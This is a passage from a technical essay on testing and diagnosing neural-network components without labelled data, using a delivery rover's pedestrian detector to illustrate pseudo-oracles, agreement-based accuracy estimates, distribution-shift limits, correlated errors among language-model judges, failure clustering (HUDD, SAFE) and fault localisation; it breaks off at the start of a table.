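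If the second detector made the mistake, the disagreement is a false alarm about the rover's own detector. Someone has to look at the image to find out which detector was wrong.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that deliberately creates inputs on which networks disagree. The program starts with an unlabelled image on which several networks agree and changes it in small steps. Each step is chosen to push one network away from the agreed answer while the others keep to it, and to activate neurons that earlier tests did not. Constraints keep the changes realistic, for example by allowing only different lighting. In one case, a steering network turned left on the original road picture but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker one. The program found thousands of such cases in 15 networks.

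The search works only if the networks differ enough. It found nothing within 1,000 steps for two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by one image, but took 257 steps on average when the sets differed by 10,000 images. Pei and colleagues also concede that the search can't find a mistake that all the networks make. They consider such shared mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently.

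Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had already tested whether independently written versions of ordinary software fail independently. They ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of one program, written by different people, and the versions failed together more often than independent errors would explain. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, quotes their conclusion that the assumption fails at the 99% confidence level for this particular program. Detectors can also fail together because of their training data, since two teams may well train on street scenes that both lack crouching people.

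### Three detectors and an assumption

With three detectors and the assumption of independent errors, engineers can turn agreement into an estimate. If each errs on a share e of the images, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose every pair agrees on 90.5% of images:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.905, and therefore (1 − 2e)² = 2 × 0.905 − 1 = 0.81

So 1 − 2e is either 0.9 or −0.9, and the error rate e is either 5% or 95%. If the detectors do better than chance, e is 5%. The third detector is necessary when the error rates differ, because solving for three unknown error rates requires three rates of agreement.

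Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) used the consistency between classifiers to estimate their accuracy without labels. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, they report estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy on two real datasets.

Now suppose that all three detectors also fail together on 10% of the images, the ones with people in unusual postures, and err independently on the rest. The shared failures count as agreement. To bring the total to 90.5%, the detectors must agree on 0.805 / 0.9 = 89.4% of the other images, which corresponds to an error rate of 5.6% there. The true error rate is then

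0.10 + 0.90 × 0.056 ≈ 0.15

or three times the estimate. More unlabelled images would not expose the mistake. In both cases all three detectors agree on 85.75% of images, and each is the odd one out on 4.75%. The consequences for a majority vote are even greater: it is wrong on 0.7% of images in the first case and on almost 11% in the second.

The independence assumption can fail even when detectors miss people independently of one another. Suppose 10% of images contain a person, each detector independently misses half of these people, and there are no false alarms. Each detector is wrong on 5% of all images, and each pair agrees on 95%. The formula gives an error rate of 2.6%, about half the true rate, because every error falls on the same tenth of the images. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) calls the 2014 solution for independent classifiers incorrect and argues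 that agreement rates use too little of the data. Three detectors can give eight combinations of answers for an image, and a count of agreements merges most of them.

### Changing the picture

A metamorphic relation specifies how a program's output should change, if at all, when its input changes. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° may still know that it equals the sine of 143°, so a program that gives different results for the two is wrong for at least one of them. For the rover, an image and its mirror image should lead to the same report. If an image scores 0.31 and its mirror image 0.56, one of the two reports is wrong, but a tester can't tell which from the scores.

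The check raises a false alarm if the change alters the right answer. Mirroring turns a "keep left" sign into "keep right", and darkening a picture far enough makes the person in it invisible. The check also can't detect a mistake that the detector makes both before and after the change. If the crouching man scores 0.31 and his mirror image 0.29, the relation holds even though the detector missed him in both pictures.

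Guerriero, in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, considers metamorphic testing unsuitable for measuring reliability because it can't work with unlabelled data. Mirroring does work on unlabelled images, but the share of broken relations isn't an error rate, because a detector that never reports a person satisfies the mirror relation every time.

Engineers can make a test image with a known right answer by pasting a person into a picture of an empty pavement. But they have to choose which people to paste, and they may also overlook a posture that nobody thought of when collecting the training images.

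### What the street allows

Other checks use knowledge about the world, such as the fact that people do not vanish for a tenth of a second. If the camera channel reports a pedestrian in ten successive images, none in the next three and a pedestrian again after that, the gap is suspicious. This check can raise a false alarm, because the pedestrian may have walked behind a lamp post. A more serious problem is that it cannot detect the rover's top event, in which the channel reports no pedestrian in any of the 30 images and so leaves no gap.

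Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) follow up the 2014 paper with the same main title by using logical constraints between several classifiers. If one classifier outputs "empty pavement" and another outputs "pedestrian on the pavement", at least one is wrong.

Guerriero's physical rule for a self-driving car counts an output as a failure if the proximity alarm is on and the car is moving faster than 0.1 km/h. According to Guerriero, rules of this type miss many failures but never flag a correct output. This rule avoids flagging correct outputs only if the proximity alarm is right.

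The rover's ultrasonic sensor allows a similar check, which flags every case where there is an echo but the camera channel reports nobody. With the miss rates that include rain, it catches about 16 of the camera channel's 20 misses in 1,000 encounters. Both channels miss the other 4, nearly always in the rain, so the check is least useful in the weather where the camera is worst. It also flags objects that aren't people. If the rover stops for 400 bins, bollards and parked scooters in the same period, the engineers get about 416 flags, of which 16 are missed pedestrians.

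### Rules against a majority vote

Guerriero compared a set of such rules, called a test oracle surrogate, with a majority vote. The component was LeNet-5, a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, trained on 28,000 images. Another 39,500 images with their labels removed represented everyday use. Each of five repetitions tested the network on 20,000 of them.

The surrogate combined three sources of rules. Guerriero wrote two rules by hand, and a program extracted others from the training images. A second learned model was trained on LeNet-5's output probabilities for 2,500 labelled images to recognise the pattern of a wrong answer. The majority vote used LeNet-5 and two additional networks. If all three gave different answers, LeNet-5's answer counted as right.

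| Oracle | Failures it counted | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Majority of three networks | 1.4% | 4.0% |

On average, the rules underestimated the network's reliability by 3.78 percentage points, and the vote overestimated it by 2.58 points. Guerriero prefers the rules because an underestimate is safer. But these averages don't show how often each oracle misjudged individual images. The rules counted more failures than there were, and the excess was 49% of their count, so at least 49% of the failures they counted were false alarms. The vote counted 64% fewer failures than there were, so it missed at least 64% of them. Both shares could be higher, because false alarms and missed failures cancel out in the totals.

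The experiment also gave the two handwritten rules information that wouldn't be available in everyday use. Both required knowing whether each digit was in the lower half (0 to 4) or the upper half (5 to 9), and counted an answer from the wrong half as a failure. That information is part of the correct answer, and for a detector that only answers yes or no, the equivalent would be the whole answer.

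### Distance from the training data

A detector is more likely to be wrong on images unlike those it learned from, and engineers can measure that difference without labels. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) does this with several statistical distances. The simplest, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

where F(x) is the share of training values up to x and G(x) the share of new values up to x. If 20% of the training images but 65% of this evening's images are darker than some level, and the gap is no wider at any other level, D is 0.45. The system trusts the classifier while the distance is small, collects more data if it is in doubt, and calls a human or switches to another method if the distance is large.

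*SafeML* also converts the distances into estimates of accuracy, which can be far too high for a weak classifier. One test used a linear classifier on two classes that no straight line can separate. The classifier was right 59% of the time on average and 51% in the worst of ten rounds, but the estimates from five of the distance measures ranged from 76% to 99%. A close match between new data and the training data does not show that the classifier learned the training data properly.

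The successor method, SafeML II, therefore begins by checking that the classifier is accurate enough. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues applied it to German traffic signs in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, comparing the images pixel by pixel. A distance measure that had worked on tables of numbers followed the changes in accuracy on these images only after they added a significance test to discard distances that could be due to chance.

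Aslansefat and colleagues collected 15 images before calculating a distance. At the rover's ten images a second, that takes 1.5 seconds, half of the time available for detecting a pedestrian. They acknowledge that the method may handle sudden changes poorly. Comparing pixels is also easier for small pictures of single signs than for street scenes, where the same pixel may show a wall in one image and a coat in the next.

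Fresh snow would raise a false alarm if the detector copes with snow. *SafeML* mentions this limit, since some classifiers are robust to a change in the data. The crouching man would instead cause a missed alarm, because he takes up a small part of an ordinary picture of a pavement at dusk and the distance hardly changes when he appears.

### Confidence scores

A score close to the threshold is a sign that the answer may be wrong. For a yes-or-no detector, the confidence in an answer is the larger of the score and one minus the score, so an answer of "nobody there" at a score of 0.31 has a confidence of 0.69. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence over a batch, but networks are often too confident on unfamiliar data.

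Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use labelled data to set a confidence cut-off for estimating the error rate on unlabelled data. Suppose the detector is wrong on 50 of 1,000 labelled images. The engineers set the cut-off so that exactly 50 of those images have lower confidence, say at 0.72. If 120 of 1,000 unlabelled images from a new street fall below 0.72, they estimate an error rate of 12% there. The method does not identify the misjudgements, because the 50 labelled images below the cut-off may not be the 50 that the detector got wrong.

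The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after a standard adjustment of the confidence scores. The middle column estimates accuracy from how often two networks disagree after being trained on the same images with different random choices.

| Test images | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
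| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Entity-30, familiar kinds | 14.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| Entity-30, new kinds | 26.3 | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| Non-living-26, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Non-living-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

"New kinds" are varieties of a class that were missing from the training images, such as dog breeds the network was never trained on. The cut-off did best in every row, but it was still wrong by 11 to 18 points with new kinds of object. A person in an unfamiliar posture is an example of a new kind. Fog can cause the opposite mistake by lowering the detector's confidence in answers that are still right.

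### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of change. Suppose the rover's images are of two kinds. The detector reports those with a clear human shape and doesn't report those without one. On the old street, 100 of 1,000 images contain a person. The detector reports 80 of them, misses 20 and raises no false alarms. On a new street, it reports 160 of 1,000 images, and nobody has labelled any of them.

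One explanation is label shift: there are more people, but they look the same as before. In that case, the detector still reports 80% of them, so there are 200 people and it has missed 40. Another explanation is covariate shift, where each kind of image is as likely to contain a person as before. On the old street, 20 of the 920 images without a report contained a person. At the same rate, the 840 images without a report on the new street contain about 18. The unlabelled images fit both explanations equally well, so they can't show whether the detector's misses have doubled or fallen slightly.

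The general result assumes that the engineers know everything about the old labelled data and about the new images except their labels. Even then, they can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions also determine how likely each answer is for each new image. For example, two detectors might differ only on low shapes at dusk, which one reports as people and the other does not. If a method gave the accuracy of both, the difference between them would reveal how often those shapes are people, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the right answers.

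Newer methods still need an assumption, but a different one. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume covariate shift. It addresses cases where the population changes and the data deteriorate at the same time, as when the rover meets more crouching people and also has mud on its lens. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on many examples of data changes, each paired with the resulting accuracy, to predict a new model's accuracy on unlabelled data. This should work to the extent that the new change resembles the examples.

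A less ambitious aim is to rank models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes estimating performance on unlabelled data as an open problem, and only tries to identify which of several models would do best in a new hospital. Its method groups the images by predicted probability, gives each group first one provisional label and then the opposite one, and measures how much the classifiers trained on the two labellings differ.

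For the rover, a small number of labels would settle the question. If 40 of the 840 images without a report contain a person, a reviewer will find them in 70 minutes by spending five seconds on each of the 840 images.

### Language models marking each other's answers

Developers often use one language model as a judge of another model's answers. This is a pseudo-oracle, and it depends on the two models making different mistakes.

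Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge that marks answers against its own therefore overrates models weaker than itself. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of questions, and the other model is wrong on those and on another 10%. If they give the same answer to 60% of the questions that both get wrong, the judge estimates the other model's accuracy at 80% + 6% = 86% instead of 80%. The judge underrates a model better than itself, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

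An engineer who relies on such comparisons wants to know how many errors they miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. If two yes-or-no detectors disagree on 6% of images and are both wrong on another 5%, this measure is 5/11, or 45%.

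Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical for human forecasters.

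Counts alone can sometimes show that a judge is unreliable. Corrada-Emmanuel took 25 pairs of answers and compared two judges, who each had to choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. GPT-4 chose the first answer 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. The other judge, a vote of the people who had compiled the dataset, chose them 5, 10 and 10 times. Suppose both judges must be right on at least 70% of the cases of each type. GPT-4 chose the first answer 4 times, so that answer can really be better in at most 5 cases. GPT-4's 3 ties allow at most 4 real ties, and the human vote's 10 choices of the second answer allow at most 14 cases where it is really better. These limits account for at most 23 of the 25 cases, so at least one judge must be right on less than 70% of the cases of some type.

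The calculation doesn't identify which one. The counts don't support Corrada-Emmanuel's claim that any standard above about 46% would trigger this alarm. With 6, 15 and 4 cases of the three types, both judges could be right on at least two thirds of each type.

### Answers that arrive later

A later output sometimes reveals an earlier miss. For example, the camera channel may miss a man at 4 metres and then report him at 2 metres. An engineer can then trace him back through the recording and mark the 20 earlier images as misses, unless the man had only just stepped into the path. This does not work for the rover's top event, because in that case the channel never reports the man.

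A collision also reveals a misjudgement, but if a pedestrian steps aside in time, the error goes unrecorded. An engineer who counts only collisions will therefore underestimate how often the rover fails to brake.

The model that marks possible tumours in scans has a similar problem, because the hospital discovers its false alarms sooner than its misses. A marked spot may lead to a biopsy within days, but a tumour that both the model and the physicians overlooked may not come to light for years. Suppose that the model marks 90 of 100 tumours, biopsies confirm all 90, and 2 of the 10 missed tumours come to light in the first year. The hospital's records then show 2 misses among 92 known tumours, a miss rate of about 2% instead of the true 10%.

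## Grouping misjudgements to suggest causes

When the camera channel misses one crouching man at dusk, near the bottom edge of the picture, many branches of the tree could explain the miss. A hundred misses are easier to explain than one. At a miss rate of 0.02, the rover collects that many in 5,000 encounters, and with the miss rates used so far, 55 of them happen in rain. Suppose that 30 of the other 45 show somebody crouching or sitting, and that 8 show different people behind the same grey blotch in the lower left corner. The blotch stays in place when the people change, so it belongs in the scene branch. The crouching and sitting people probably belong under mapping, and the analyst can check how the training images cover those postures. The last 7 have nothing obvious in common.

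A feature shared by the misses suggests a cause only if it is rarer among the encounters that went well. All 100 misses show a pavement, but so do the other 4,900 encounters. Rain is present in 55% of the misses but only 10% of all encounters, so it is a plausible cause.

An engineer can sort 100 pictures by eye. For several thousand, researchers use clustering, in which a program puts similar items together without predefined groups. Someone still has to define "similar", and a research group in Luxembourg has tried two definitions, working with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors.

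### HUDD: failures with similar reasons

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, treat two failures as similar if the same neurons influenced both answers. Their method is called HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, where DNN stands for deep neural network). It works as follows:

1. Run the network on labelled test images and keep the ones it gets wrong.
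2. For each of these, calculate how much every neuron contributed to the answer. The result for one layer is a heatmap.
3. Within a layer, measure the distance between every two heatmaps, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.
4. Put each image in a cluster of its own, then repeatedly merge the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. Choose the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly makes them tighter.
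5. Do this for every layer and keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
6. Let an engineer look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

Step 2 uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the chosen answer and hands it back through the network. In the simplest version, neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ) · Rₖ

where a is a neuron's output, w a connection's weight (negative weights count as zero), and k runs over the neurons in the next layer. If a neuron with relevance 6 gets inputs of 2 and 1 over equal weights, it passes back 4 and 2.

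Fahmy and colleagues tried this on six networks. Four use simulated images of faces or eyes to judge gaze direction, whether the eyes are open, head pose and the position of facial landmarks. The other two use photographs, one to recognise traffic signs and the other to tell whether a person wears glasses.

The gaze clusters lead to different parts of the fault tree. Some contain eyes whose pupils are barely visible, and others contain eyes looking almost exactly along the border between two of the eight classes, such as "top centre" and "top right". In one cluster the eyes look straight ahead, which none of the eight classes covers. The network gave these images various wrong answers, and more training images with the same eight labels would not help, because the specification lacks a class for them.

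Fahmy and colleagues used the simulator's settings to check clusters more systematically. For three of the networks, they listed values of these settings that were likely to cause failures, such as a gaze angle on a border. They counted a cluster as explained if, for one of these settings, its images had at least 50% less variance than all the failures together and an average close to a listed value. That was true of 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 8 of 14 clusters for open and closed eyes, and 15 of 17 head-pose clusters.

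This check is lenient. Each gaze class is 45° wide, and "close" means within a quarter of that width from a border, so half of all possible angles qualify. The two unexplained head-pose clusters are more interesting because their faces show white teeth, which never appear in the training images and which nobody had put on the list. Clustering may therefore help an analyst drawing a fault tree by suggesting a basic event that no expert thought of.

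### SAFE: failures that look alike

HUDD needs access to every layer of the network, which an engineer who buys a finished detector may not have. SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction) works without this access. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes how SAFE sends the failed images through a different network, VGG16, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a general picture collection. SAFE takes 512 numbers from near VGG16's output as a description of each picture and compresses them to 256 with principal component analysis.

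DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, then forms the clusters. It finds core images, which have at least a minimum number of neighbours within a set distance, and joins core images within that distance of each other into one cluster. For the head-pose network, a distance of 0.9 and a minimum of 9 neighbours gave 20 clusters from 1,580 failures. An image that has too few neighbours, none of them a core image, is left out of the results as noise. If the rover has missed only one person in a wheelchair, that miss will probably be left out.

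In the check against simulator settings, SAFE did as well as HUDD or better. The share of explained clusters was typically 86% for gaze (HUDD also 86%), 100% for open and closed eyes (HUDD 57%) and 90% for head pose (HUDD 88%). SAFE's clusters also matched more of the troublesome values on the list. Extracting SAFE's features took at most three and a half minutes per network, while HUDD's heatmaps took up to 65 minutes.

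SAFE uses the network under investigation only to select the pictures it got wrong. It then groups those pictures by how alike they look, whether or not their common feature contributed to the mistakes. HUDD at least compares what influenced the network's answers. Neither method examines the pictures that the network got right, so neither can show whether a common feature, such as rain or pavement, occurs more often among the mistakes. An engineer should therefore also count how often a cluster's common feature occurs among the correct outputs.

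Somebody also has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common. Attaoui and colleagues showed 19 doctoral students random images from SAFE's clusters and asked them to identify the common feature. The students' answers were right 89% of the time with five images and 74% with fifteen, though a difference of this size could be chance in such a small group. They chose their answers from a list that included the right one, whereas an engineer looking at the head-pose failures would have to think of teeth unprompted.

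### What retraining on the clusters achieved

Both methods also choose new training images. The engineers collect unlabelled images, the program picks those closest to the clusters, and people label only these. The engineers then retrain the network on the old and new images. The table gives the percentage of correct results on the test images after retraining, and includes retraining with randomly chosen new images for comparison.

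| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 96.74 |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 96.29 |
| Head pose | 44.07 | 66.30 | 68.13 | 69.58 |
| Face landmarks | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 | 79.17 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 93.47 |
| Glasses | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 | 97.14 |

Choosing images by cluster improved the face-landmark result from 45% to 79%, but random images alone brought it to almost 74%, so the improvement supports the clusters less strongly than its size suggests. In the last four rows, random images achieved at least 84% of SAFE's gain. For the eyes, though, choosing by cluster nearly doubled the gain from random images. SAFE's largest lead over HUDD, on the landmarks, may be partly due to its having 659 newly labelled images to HUDD's 502.

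Some of the advantage over random selection may also be due to fitting this particular test set, because the clusters come from failures on the test images, the new pictures resemble those failures, and the final score is measured on the same test images. Scoring on a fresh set of images would measure how much of it is.

Better accuracy after retraining doesn't identify the cause either, because retraining might stop the rover from missing crouching people whether the original problem was a gap in the data or bad labels. Attaoui and colleagues say that SAFE does not determine the cause automatically. They advise engineers to look through the clusters for gross defects such as a missing class, then retrain, and change the network's design only if retraining doesn't help enough. An engineer who wants to confirm a suspected cause needs a replacement test.

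### Ninety-nine combinations

HUDD and SAFE differ in several respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) split the methods into components and tested all 99 combinations of eleven ways of describing an image, three ways of handling the compression (including none) and three clustering algorithms. The six networks partly overlapped with the earlier ones and included some that predict a steering angle, locate other cars, and detect a child left alone on the back seat.

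To know the right grouping, the researchers planted the failures. They took test images that a network handled correctly and altered them so that it failed, for example by adding a mask, sunglasses or blur. A cluster's purity is then

purity = (images with its most common planted cause) / (all images in the cluster)

If 18 of 20 images in a cluster are blurred, its purity is 90%, the minimum for the blur to count as found by that cluster.

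The authors recommend describing the images with VGG16, as SAFE does, compressing the descriptions with UMAP instead of principal component analysis, and clustering them with DBSCAN. This combination reached an average purity of 94.3% and found 28 of the 29 planted failures. Training VGG16 and similar networks further on the task made the clusters less pure. According to the authors, this training taught the networks features of normal images at the expense of more general ones.

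Heatmaps did worse, with a median purity of 65% for a set of combinations that also includes descriptions from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows which parts of the picture influenced the network's output, while blur affects the whole picture. Two blurred faces can end up in different clusters if one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes.

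The choice of planted failures favours descriptions of the whole picture. The researchers gave all six networks noisy, blurred, darkened and scaled-down images, which make up 24 of the 29 cases. The other five involve an object in the scene, such as a hand in front of a face. An engineer can measure darkness without clustering, but has no equally simple way to measure a missing posture.

The recommended combination also produced 174 clusters for its 28 failures, about six per failure. The authors calculate that engineers save 91% of the work, assuming that viewing a cluster as a short animation takes no longer than viewing one image. If engineers instead look at five images per cluster, as in the SAFE experiment, they may have to view 870 of the 1,990 altered images, which reduces the saving to 56%.

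Rare failures are harder to find. When a planted cause accounted for less than 18% of the failing images, the recommended combination found it 85% of the time, compared with 100% for more common causes. Below 5%, none of the best combinations did well. Crouching is common enough to avoid this problem if it accounts for 30 of 100 misses, but wheelchair use probably isn't.

### Failures nobody planted

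The comparison also tested natural failures from three of the simulated networks, those for gaze, open or closed eyes, and head pose. The recommended combination again found every listed cause, with an average purity of 87%. A version of HUDD's heatmaps, combined with UMAP and DBSCAN, had the purest clusters, at 92%, and found 91% of the causes. Heatmaps did much better here than the results with planted failures would suggest. The recommended combination found only 51% of the causes when DBSCAN was replaced with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

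These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody knows the true causes of the natural failures, so the researchers again assumed them from simulator settings. They also counted a cause as found if it was the most common one in a cluster, whereas before it had to account for 90% of the cluster. They left out failures that matched no listed cause, although those are the ones for which an analyst most needs suggestions. These made up 44% of the failures for open and closed eyes and 45% for head pose. Of the 283 remaining images of open and closed eyes, 279 shared one assumed cause, so a single cluster containing all of them would have been almost 99% pure.

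The rover's pictures also differ from these because a crouching man takes up a small part of a street scene, whereas the faces and eyes fill the frame. A description of the whole picture may well group the misses by street instead of by posture. The steering and car-location networks do use full road scenes, but the only failures planted in them were noise, blur, darkness and scale. The car-location network also counted as failing when it reported a car in the wrong place, not when it overlooked one. Cropping to the area around each missed person before clustering might help, although somebody would have to mark the people first.

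### Suspicious neurons

Fault localisation ranks parts of the network instead of grouping its failures. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a line of code is suspicious if it runs in many failing tests and few passing ones. In *DeepFault* (2019), Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen apply it to neurons. For each neuron they count the wrong outputs during which it was active (a_f) or inactive (n_f), and the right outputs during which it was active (a_s). One of the formulas they use, known as Ochiai, gives the suspiciousness

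S = a_f / √((a_f + n_f) · (a_f + a_s))

Suppose the detector gets 50 of 1,000 labelled images wrong. Neuron A is active on 40 of those 50 and on 60 of the other 950, so its suspiciousness score is 40 / √(50 × 100) ≈ 0.57. Neuron B is active on 45 of the 50 and on 855 of the others, so its score is 45 / √(50 × 900) ≈ 0.21. B is active in more of the failures, but it scores lower because it is active on 90% of all images. HUDD and SAFE leave out this comparison with correct outputs.

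DeepFault then creates new images that excite the suspicious neurons, to try to make the network fail. If it does fail, this shows that these neurons can contribute to errors, but not that they caused the original 50. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee argue in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* that scoring neurons separately ignores how an error travels from layer to layer. They look for suspicious chains of neurons, which they select with the same relevance calculation that HUDD uses.

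A programmer can compare a suspicious line of code with its purpose and correct it, but neuron A has no stated purpose. Switching it off might repair up to 40 wrong answers, but it might also spoil 60 right ones. Even if the engineers adjust its weights without such damage, their next training run will start from new random weights, and the same shortage of crouching people may affect other neurons. The ranking identifies neurons, but the cause the engineers can remove is in the training data. Fahmy and colleagues add that DeepFault doesn't distinguish between causes. If A is active both for crouching people and for people in rain, it gets one score for the two problems.

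### Symptoms of a faulty training run

Some causes are mistakes in the program that trains the network. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, collected such mistakes from code repositories, a programmers' question-and-answer site and interviews with practitioners. They sorted them into five main categories: the model, its data formats and inputs, the training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to other software. The training category includes poor data, and Attaoui and colleagues assign the problems in SAFE's clusters to that category.

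A developer can often recognise a faulty training run before looking at individual outputs. AutoTrainer, a tool that Attaoui and colleagues describe, checks for five symptoms. The loss may swing up and down or fall too slowly. The gradients, which tell each layer how to change its weights, may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Many neurons may output zero for every input. The tool then tries to repair the training automatically, but it can find only causes that its developers defined in advance.

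*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical and Explainable Classification* (2025) presents DEFault, a tool that covers more kinds of fault. It uses measurements taken during training to detect whether a program is faulty, and then to identify the category of fault. It then examines the program's structure, such as its layer types, to narrow down the cause. On 52 faulty programs from real projects, DEFault detected about 94% of the faults and identified the cause of about 63%. Because all 52 programs were faulty, these figures don't measure false alarms on sound programs.

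None of this would have helped with the man tying his shoe, because the detector's training program did exactly what the developers intended. A detector trained on 100,000 images with only 40 crouching people can still have a smoothly falling loss and normal gradients throughout training.

### Where the failures come from

HUDD, SAFE and DeepFault all require the wrong outputs to be identified first. This was mostly easy in the Luxembourg experiments, because a simulator that draws an eye also sets the direction of its gaze. The rover's engineers would have to use a substitute oracle to identify wrong outputs.

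For example, missed pedestrians make up less than 4% of the ultrasonic check's flags, and the rest are objects such as bins and bollards. Even the best combinations did poorly with planted failures that rare. If some of the pedestrians were crouching and others were standing in rain, each group is even smaller. Clustering could still be a useful first step, because the bins and bollards probably look enough alike to form their own clusters, and an engineer can discard each of those clusters all at once.

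## Testing which cause was at work

Suppose the engineers have found a cluster of missed pedestrians, all in the rain. Rain may have caused the misses through drops on the lens, the code that prepares the image, or a shortage of rainy training images. The cluster would look the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, the engineers have to change something and see whether the misses go away.

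### What observation leaves open

Studying the records is cheaper than experimenting, but it rarely settles the cause. For an image x with the right answer y,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x)

Unlabelled images show only the first factor, how often each kind of image occurs. The second factor, how often "pedestrian" is the right answer for that kind of image, can change without any sign in the unlabelled images. This is also why estimates of accuracy without labels need an assumption.

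On the rover's old street, say, 50 of 1,000 images show a low dark shape at dusk. Five of the shapes are people and the rest are bags, and the detector reports none of them. On a new street, 75 of 1,000 images show such a shape. Thirty of these are people, and the detector misses them all. The engineers can see without labels that low shapes have become more common. If one in ten were still a person, the misses would have risen only from 5 to 7.5. The visible change alone therefore explains 2.5 of the 25 additional misses, or a tenth of the increase.

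Labels would reveal the 30 misses, but each miss would still fit several branches of the tree. Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, give a criterion for what a set of records can settle. Consider every history that is compatible with the records. They settle a claim C only if C has the same truth value in all of these histories:

C(h₁) = C(h₂) for any two compatible histories h₁ and h₂

Suppose the rover's log contains the crouching man's score of 0.31 but not the software version, and a new version of the trimming code went out that week. Every history compatible with the log includes that score, but only some include the new code cutting off his legs, so the engineers can't determine from the log alone whether it did.

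### A loss with too many explanations

Liu and Chen developed the criterion for a real system that picks Chinese shares. Language-model agents make most of the changes to its code, on human instructions, and a person carries out the trades. Between March and June 2026, the account lost 14.8% while the market index gained 5.7%. Between July and September, it gained 15.2% while the index lost 12.5%. Different versions of the model may have produced the losses and the gains, so the change in the market may not explain the recovery. The development records list seven changes to code and settings between March and June, and nobody kept a complete record of which version produced which recommendation.

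Liu and Chen distinguish four levels of claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. With the rover as an example, they are:

1. Outcome: the rover did not brake.
2. Symptom: the camera channel missed more people than a stated reference, such as its test results, would lead one to expect.
3. Subsystem: the misses occur with the new trimming code and not with the old.
4. Cause: an experiment, or a well-justified substitute for one, shows that the trimming code made the difference.

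Liu and Chen's own evidence reaches the second level, and even there the conclusion depends on what the result is compared with. In March the account lost 4.3%, but the index lost 5.5%. June's result was in the bottom 5.4% of 5,000 simulated portfolios with randomly ranked shares, while the result for the whole year was in the top 1.0%. They also singled out June after seeing its result.

A plausible diagnosis can be irrelevant. In June, a language model reviewing the system proposed changing a setting to move the end of a training period. That setting did not control the end of the period in the mode then in use, and the developers skipped the proposal.

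Liu and Chen propose storing a provenance record with every recommendation to identify the code version, settings, model files, input data and anything a person changed before trading. They have not yet tested whether this improves diagnosis. They acknowledge that a record may prove that one version of the loading code produced a recommendation, but not that the other version would have avoided the loss, because nobody can rerun the market of that March.

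The rover's engineers can rerun a miss if they kept the raw and prepared pictures, the scores, the software version and a copy of the weights.

### From the lens to the weights

A replacement test changes one element at a time, but the engineers should first rerun the system unchanged, because a miss that disappears on its own would make any replacement look successful. The table follows the branches of the rover's fault tree for the crouching man and gives rough costs.

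| What the engineers replace | If the miss disappears | If the miss remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
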